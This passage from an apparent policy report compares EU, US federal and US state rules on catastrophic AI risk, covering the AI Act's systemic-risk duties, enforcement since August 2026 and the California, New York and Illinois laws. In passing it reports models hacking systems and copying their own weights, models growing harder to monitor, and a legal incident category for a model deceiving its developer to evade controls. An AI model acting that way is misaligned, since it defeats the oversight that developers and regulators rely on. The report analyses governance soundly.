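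The sample also mixes enacted texts with proposals. Across the whole archive, 44% of the documents classed as binding law were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals, according to a summary of the April 2026 update by CSET and MIT. Counting such documents therefore measures what legislators have written more than what the law requires.

Other documents are not counted at all. Hung and colleagues excluded state laws, so SB 53 does not appear, and their study period ended before the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. A strict general law on dangerous pathogens would therefore add nothing to a country's total, even if it stopped someone from using a model's advice to make a pathogen. Some national security documents are secret, so they cannot be counted either.

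A short list of well-known instruments can give nearly the opposite picture from the federal documents. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 (the instrument ignores the risk) to 3 (it has both provisions and enforcement). The average score was 0.64. Of the eight groups of risks, "alignment and control" scored highest, at 1.04, and "economic and systemic" lowest, at 0.30. In the federal documents, AI pursuing its own goals ranks in the lower half of the 24 risks by number of mentions.

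The two scales differ, and Franklin did the scoring alone, so the numbers are not comparable. The contrast in ranking still makes sense, because most legislation that mentions AI concerns something ordinary, such as procurement or training for civil servants. The instruments that people single out as important AI governance are more likely to concern advanced models, the subject of the texts that discuss control.

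An archive can show how much of a legislature's output on AI concerns catastrophe, although the share will usually be very small for any legislature that writes a lot about AI. A short list can show how well the main instruments deal with catastrophe. The short list is more useful for comparing the four jurisdictions, because one serious law on the subject matters more than a hundred bills that never mention it. But whoever draws up the list can decide the result, so it needs selection rules that someone else could apply.

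### What a matched comparison requires

Most comparisons make the simpler mistake of comparing different kinds of text. Zeng and colleagues, for example, represent the EU with two laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. They represent China with five texts, ranging from binding measures to a technical standard, and the United States with only Biden's order. They do not include the United Kingdom.

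At the middle level of their hierarchy, they found 23 of the 45 categories in the EU's texts and 23 in China's. The EU figure includes risks that appear only in recitals, the non-binding opening paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose. When the team counted only risks with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, the figure fell to 7. Part of that drop comes from excluding the data protection law, and the team did not apply the same filter to China, so comparing 7 with 23 would be no fairer than comparing the original figures. A study should treat non-binding passages the same way in every jurisdiction.

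The American figure is uncertain because the paper gives 20 categories in a chart caption and 16 in the text. It also reports seven categories shared by all three jurisdictions but lists ten. None of the ten covers weapons or mass casualties, and the closest to catastrophic risk is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. The list shows that the three governments worry about privacy, discrimination and misrepresentation, but it gives almost no evidence on whether they share a concern about catastrophe.

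*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), which does cover all four jurisdictions, shows how the choice of subject can have the same effect as the choice of documents. It assesses each jurisdiction on five criteria: how well its rules reduce risk, how much they cover, how easily they adapt, how far they require transparency and accountability, and how they involve outside groups. Its sources were laws and policy documents, academic literature, industry papers and interviews. It concludes that the EU has a structured system with heavy compliance costs, and that the American approach is decentralised and good for innovation but patchy. It describes British regulation as flexible but inconsistent between sectors, and Chinese regulation as centralised and fast, with little public scrutiny.

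These are reasonable descriptions of how the four regulate AI in general, but the case studies behind them cover different uses of AI. The European case is a hospital's tool for reading chest X-rays, the American one is self-driving cars, the British one is credit scoring by a start-up, and the Chinese one is facial recognition in public places. If the Chinese case shows less transparency than the European one, the cause might be the Chinese system, or it might be that police surveillance is less open than radiology almost everywhere. Studying the same industry in all four jurisdictions would have separated the two explanations.

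Al-Maamari also writes little about catastrophic risk, despite repeatedly using the term "high-risk". In the AI Act that term covers uses such as medical diagnosis, where an error can badly harm a patient, and it is separate from the Act's rules on systemic risk. For Britain, Al-Maamari discusses the regulators of finance, medicines and personal data but leaves out the AI Security Institute, so a ranking of attention to catastrophe based on the study would omit Britain's main institution. The paper gives examples of its sources but not a full list of documents or the number of interviews, so nobody could repeat the study with the missing material added.

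### Rules for selecting documents

*Matching documents by function.* The researcher should list the functions before looking for documents. Four are enough to start with: rules that bind developers, official guidance on managing the risk, statements of national policy, and the work programme of the public body that studies advanced models. For binding rules, the EU has the AI Act and China has its 2023 measures on generative AI. The US federal government and Britain have none, and the researcher should leave their entries blank rather than fill the British one with a research agenda so that every jurisdiction has something to code. The absence of binding rules is itself a result and belongs in the score for duty.

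This kind of mismatch is easy to overlook in an automated comparison. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) used language models to compare the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other texts. These included a South Korean statute, a French strategic review and a report on the state of AI safety in Japan, but nothing from EU institutions or China. A low similarity score between a research agenda and a statute may mean only that they serve different purposes. The scores also varied considerably between models.

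Company papers do not belong in the government count, but they can go in a separate table, where they help to show how firms interpret their duties. Draft laws written by scholars should also be kept out of the government count. A text with no official standing on the cut-off date is not evidence of how much attention a government gives a risk, even if many officials have read it. Bills that legislators have formally introduced are harder to classify, because they are official documents but may have no prospect of passing. They can be counted under a separate heading as mentions by the members who introduced them.

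*A comparison needs one cut-off date and a saved copy of the version of each document in force on that date.* Siddiqui and colleagues found that one 2024 version of a TC260 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the passage. Two coders who downloaded the standard a few months apart could give China different scores for CBRN misuse, and both would be right about the version they read. A sample that closed in April 2024 also misses TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared that September.

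Whether to include a revoked text also depends on the comparison's date. Biden's order belongs in a comparison as of April 2024 but not in one as of December 2026. A researcher who wants to show change over time can code both dates and report two results. Pooling the results would credit the United States with both a policy it has abandoned and whatever replaced it.

To separate emphasis from length, a study has to publish the total number of passages it examined in each document as well as the number that scored. In the sample that Siddiqui and colleagues used, American executive documents yielded an average of 18 passages each, and Chinese state documents yielded five. The researchers attribute differences of this kind mainly to the length and relevance of the documents, and Biden's order was very long. American officials could also have had more to say about AI risk.

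A comparison should also list the documents it searched that do not mention catastrophic risk. A sample assembled from other people's collections on AI safety will contain few of these, because the compilers have already left them out. For example, the Concordia AI report that supplied part of the Chinese sample is a sensible place to look for Chinese texts on safety, but it cannot show what proportion of Chinese AI policy is about safety. Measuring that would require a list of AI documents chosen without regard to whether they discuss safety, such as everything on AI that a particular agency published in a given period.

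The comparison should keep national and subnational texts apart, with one row for the American federal government and another for the states. Leaving the states out would ignore the only American laws that define catastrophic risk from AI. Merging them with the federal texts would suggest a national policy that does not exist, and might hide a conflict between the two levels. Treating every jurisdiction the same way would also mean including Chinese municipal rules and the national laws of EU member states. Few projects have time for that, so a fair compromise is to add a subnational row only for the American states, note that the other jurisdictions have no equivalent row, and make the main comparison between national governments and the EU.

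*The sample should not depend on what translators choose.* Many Chinese texts reach foreign researchers through a small number of translators, who pick documents they expect foreigners to find interesting. Siddiqui and colleagues worked in the original languages, but even they cite English versions of several important texts, from CSET, the website China Law Translate and Jeffrey Ding, who is one of the study's authors. Al-Maamari acknowledges that translations may lose legal or cultural nuance. The effect on selection is harder to see, because untranslated documents do not appear in an English-language study.

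The error could go in either direction. Translators with an interest in AI safety may favour texts that mention extreme risks, which would exaggerate China's attention to them. But a passing reference to loss of control in an emergency plan or a sectoral standard may never be translated, which would understate that attention. Researchers can reduce both errors by building the list from the Chinese-language publications of the issuing bodies, such as the Cyberspace Administration and TC260, and turning to translations only afterwards. A team without a Chinese reader can still compare the texts available in English, but it should describe the result as a comparison of translated documents and avoid concluding that Chinese policy does not address a risk.

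## Reading the EU: duties for models with systemic risk

Most of the AI Act has little to do with catastrophic risk. A coder needs Articles 51 to 55, which determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and what their providers must do about it, and the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, which turns those duties into specific steps. The chapter names particular dangers, such as biological weapons, that the articles do not mention. But it is voluntary, while the articles bind every provider, so anyone scoring the EU has to distinguish between the two.

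### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Providers can estimate this figure before training ends. Article 52 gives them two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after they learn that it will. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

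The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the training data and computing power, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes a model has great reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

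These criteria only partly track catastrophic risk. A model with a few hundred business customers may be more useful to a terrorist than one with thousands. High-impact capabilities are also defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that can help someone make a pathogen may no longer meet the definition once better models appear, even though it is no less dangerous. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations limits this problem because it does not rise automatically with the frontier, but it can still miss a capable model trained with less computing power.

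The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What providers have to do

Article 55 imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The article sets no maximum level of risk and prohibits no particular capability.

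The code's chapter, which independent experts drafted, expands these duties into ten commitments. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a company that signs to start by writing a framework that explains how it will judge and reduce systemic risks. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the risks, writes scenarios of how each could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate."

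The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself. A tier is a measurable level of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

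This go/no-go rule is the strongest promise in the chapter, but each company defines its own tiers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is therefore enforcing definitions it has little power over. Lena adds that providers make important judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. This somewhat understates what signatories promise, because their report on each model must justify in detail why its risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office can question the reasoning, but the chapter gives it no fixed limit to hold the company to.

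The chapter also does not require official approval before release. The company sends its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company supplies an interim version. The EU system is therefore closer to supervised self-assessment than to licensing.

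After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also has to report serious incidents quickly:

| Incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
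| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Some of the chapter's exemptions matter for catastrophic risk. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As freely available models improve, more models will be exempt. A company can also skip some steps for a new model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, but the chapter makes an exception for a model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks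 are unacceptable.

The Commission is still clarifying what parts of the chapter mean. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report includes a detailed checklist for providers, because clarification was most needed there.

### The four specified risks and the wider list

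Signatories must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers. The table's last column gives each risk's mention score, from 0 (none) to 2 (explicit).

| Specified risk | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier to cause, or much more harmful | 1 |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | 1 |
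| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions | 0 |

None of the four scores 2, because the chapter does not indicate how many people might die or how much money might be lost. A separate appendix mentions "permanently irreversible" harm, but as a possible feature of systemic risks in general, so a coder should not use that phrase to raise the score for loss of control.

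Recital 110, which is not binding, comes closer to a 2 than any other passage in the Act itself. It mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction with considerable negative effects on an entire city. That last description could cover an event that kills thousands of people, but it would also fit a blackout lasting one evening, so the recital scores 1 and belongs on the list of borderline passages.

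Besides the four specified risks, signatories must look for others under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to animals, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual abuse material. Signatories must analyse the four specified risks in every case, but they need to analyse any other risk only if they conclude that it is systemic for their model. They must also set measurable tiers for the four, but can use other criteria for the rest if tiers are unsuitable.

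This ordering is easy to miss in official summaries. The Commission's July 2026 statement, as McNeil quoted it, put threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory subjects, but the chapter puts them on its wider list. Three of the four compulsory subjects are pathways to catastrophe, so the chapter gives catastrophic risk more prominence than the Act does.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

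The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it counts as a full signatory for a study of catastrophic risk. The total of 22 is a poor measure of coverage, because the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Signing may not commit a smaller firm, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, to any of the steps above.

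Meta refused to sign the code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are also not on the list of signatories. Their absence matters more than it would have in 2025 because the best models with downloadable weights are now Chinese.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice still has all four duties under Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk, and it has to prove by other adequate means that it fulfils them. According to Lawfare, the Commission warns such companies in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

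It is less clear what a non-signatory has to assess. Article 55 refers only to systemic risks, and CBRN weapons and loss of control are listed only in a recital and a voluntary code. The AI Office could reasonably argue, with support from the recital, that a risk assessment for an advanced model is inadequate if it omits biological weapons. But it would have to make that argument, whereas a signatory has already accepted the list. A coder who records that EU law requires every provider to assess loss of control therefore goes slightly beyond the text.

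### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but they do not yet cover every model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The office's powers escalate. Article 91 lets the office demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare calculated that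 the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

WSGR Data Advisor noted that the office prefers to hold informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using any of these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

On 24 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some providers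 had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright in the same week. The copyright rules apply to all providers of general-purpose models and the systemic-risk rules to only a few, so this count does not show that the Commission cares more about copyright than about catastrophe. The requests were also the mildest kind. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one receives a second, and risks a fine only if it fails to answer that too.

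The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to an AFP report quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about hacks by their models that summer. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for loss of control, because a company that cannot follow what a model is doing will struggle to correct it.

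By early December the Commission had taken no further steps with OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. Euronews's October report that the EU was investigating the two companies was therefore true in the ordinary sense, but no formal proceedings had begun.

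Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code gives some support to this reading, because both companies have signed it and signatories agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

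The exemption may also apply less clearly to one of the models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face breach, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that testing it was pre-market research.

Lawfare compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months but fined no company in the first year. By that standard, the AI Office is roughly on schedule, and four months without a fine is not evidence of weak enforcement. It will be behind if early 2027 passes without formal proceedings over such widely reported incidents.

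### Staff and money

Stan's figure of 36 people refers to the unit that evaluates models. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had "over 40" people. The two figures are close and may be different counts of the same people.

In August the trade site Forkast reported that the AI Office was hiring 40 contract staff, which would bring its total to about 165. These are probably the same posts as the 38 that McNeil reported. Some of the recruits will be lawyers and paralegals. The total implies that the office already had about 125 staff, but Virkkunen had put the number at more than 140, so the two counts must use different bases. The total also covers the whole office, so it isn't comparable with the 160 people that Pour Demain recommended for general-purpose models alone.

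Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the duties took effect in 2025, put the office's budget at €46.5 million. The British institute had started with £100 million. The two figures may not cover the same period, but the AI Office's budget has to fund work on the whole Act, so the gap in spending on advanced models is probably wider than they suggest. Transformer also found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute that year.

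Few people in Brussels seem to think the office has enough resources. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reported criticism within the EU of both the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would require still more specialists.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed much of the AI Act, specifically its rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. The duties for models with systemic risk were already in force, and WSGR Data Advisor confirms that the amendment did not change when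 their enforcement starts. Lowering the EU's score in a comparison because it "postponed the AI Act" would therefore confuse high risk with systemic risk.

Under the amendment, the AI Office now also oversees certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and others embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The version that Lawfare described before adoption included systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would cover most leading chatbots. The change could help the office see how a dangerous model behaves in use, but it could equally take up the office's time with chatbot complaints unrelated to catastrophic risk.

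### Strong duties in a law about other things

The EU has the most binding duties on catastrophic risk of the four jurisdictions. Of the other three, only China has binding national rules, and those mainly concern content. California and New York also bind developers, but unlike the EU, they cannot keep a model off the market in 27 countries.

These duties take up only five of the AI Act's 113 articles. Most of the others deal with products and rights. They ban practices such as social scoring, set standards for AI in hiring or medical devices, and require companies to label AI-generated images. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the Act as a law designed to prevent catastrophe.

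A company that breaches Article 55 faces the same fine however many other duties the AI Act contains, so those duties do not make the article weaker. The Omnibus has made the systemic-risk rules more prominent for now, because the main product rules will not apply for another year. The Act's size matters mainly because the AI Office has to divide its staff between all its tasks.

A more damaging objection is that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves. An open letter from the Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups, which Uuk summarised in November, urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office can tell whether a company has submitted a risk assessment but not whether it is correct. The claim that the EU's duties are the most binding still stands, but the objection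 limits how much protection readers can infer from them.

### How the EU scores

The codebook has a numerical scale only for mention, so the other three scores are in words.

| Form of attention | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | 1 for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control | The recital and the code name all three but do not clearly describe harm above the threshold. |
| Duty | Strong | Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, though only the code specifies the dangers. |
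| Enforcement | Early | The AI Office has sent formal requests, but there is no public record of a formal investigation or fine under these rules. |
| Resources | Moderate, and low for the task | About 40 people work on the safety of advanced models, in an office that also has to supervise much of the rest of the Act. |

The enforcement score is the most likely to change soon. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would raise it, even before any fine. If a court ruled that the research exemption applies to escapes during testing, the duty score would have to fall, because the rules would then not cover some of the loss-of-control incidents that most worry the Commission.

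## Reading the United States: federal measures and state laws

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. No federal law requires this, and the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop states from requiring it. The two levels of government disagree about whether such duties should exist, so each needs its own scores.

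### Federal policy without standing duties

Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the main statement of national policy has been the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that the plan's first item promises the industry freedom from "bureaucratic red tape".

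Later in the document, the plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks, both in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It calls on the government to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers. A section on biosecurity warns that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. It recommends requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This requirement, one of the plan's most concrete measures against mass casualties, would apply to biology laboratories rather than AI companies.

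On controllability, the plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on the grounds that the armed forces and others with lives at stake will struggle to use systems they cannot predict. The passage does not mention the possibility that people could lose the ability to direct or shut down an advanced system.

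Under the codebook, the plan scores 1 for CBRN misuse and 1 for cyber offence, because it names both without indicating how many people might die. It scores 0 for loss of control. The passage on control research belongs on the list of borderline cases, since a coder could reasonably argue that funding research on controlling AI implies some worry about failing to control it. A keyword search for "control" would wrongly count the passage as a clear mention.

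The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the evaluation work. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute and changing its mission. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under its mandate, it must also assess foreign models and oppose what the department considers burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

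CAISI's published work reflects this mixture. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on performance, cost, security and censorship. It found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding matters for anyone who gives such an agent access to their email, but it does not meet the severity test. A comparison of resources should therefore not count CAISI's whole budget as spending on catastrophic risk, just as it should not count all of the British institute's.

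CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and the White House cannot enforce the September 2026 accord in which company heads promised independent audits. But the federal government can coerce companies without an AI statute. Representative Ted Lieu wrote that a Commerce Department export control directive took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline in June 2026. If he is right, the department has gone further against a model than the EU's AI Office had by early December. It did so through an order to one company, which gives other developers no general rule to follow.

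### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

| Proposal | Main provision on catastrophic risk | Status in December 2026 |
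|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced systems before release | Bill, introduced September 2025; not passed |
| Great American AI Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | Draft bill, released June 2026; not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Bill, introduced July 2026; in committee |

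The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create the strictest duty of the three. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. No state law requires government testing before release, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

The Great American AI Act would impose duties on developers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill would write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

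Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A coder who read only the passages on catastrophic risk would score the draft well and miss that it might weaken developers' existing duties.

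Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Of the three proposals, the bill deals most directly with loss of control.

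Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, another "kill switch" bill, is easy to confuse with the House bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers Kennedy's bill. He asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop by objecting. The headline is accurate, but the block does not show that most senators opposed the bill, and it does not affect the status of the House bill.

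Some senators want to go further. Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, but as of mid-September neither his proposal nor Kennedy's bill had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

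The next Congress may be keener to regulate AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that some members of that Congress want strict AI regulation but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a strict law would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

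All this activity is good evidence that members of Congress worry about catastrophic risk, but it adds nothing to the score for duty.

### Three state laws, duty by duty

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The enacted texts fit this description. They share whole paragraphs, including a definition of catastrophic risk that scores 2 on all three named pathways, but differ in their deadlines and who checks the companies.

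| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
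| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistle-blower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order used the same threshold, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The EU therefore presumes that a model between the two thresholds poses systemic risk, while the three US laws don't cover it.

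The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer must report incidents, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. That report need only cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so the developer can comply without mentioning catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a very dangerous model, fail to report an incident and face no civil penalty under those clauses.

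A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

These laws require a company to describe its approach, but they set no minimum level of caution. They also lack the EU code's rule that a company must hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Their force comes from making a company's own promises binding. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty, even if the framework goes well beyond what the state could have demanded. The obvious weakness is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. It must publish a justification within 30 days of any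 material change, so the public would see it weaken its commitments, but the laws don't prevent it from doing so.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped in later negotiations under heavy industry influence. The article also explains that the Illinois audits check companies against their own standards. A developer could therefore pass without testing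 whether its model helps with biological weapons, as long as it had never promised to.

The state laws expressly cover a developer's internal use of its own models, whereas the AI Act's research exemption leaves its application to internal testing in dispute. The framework must explain how the company manages the catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. This is one of the most useful provisions in the American texts for addressing loss of control, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it.

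*Incident reports.* Each of the three laws lists the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

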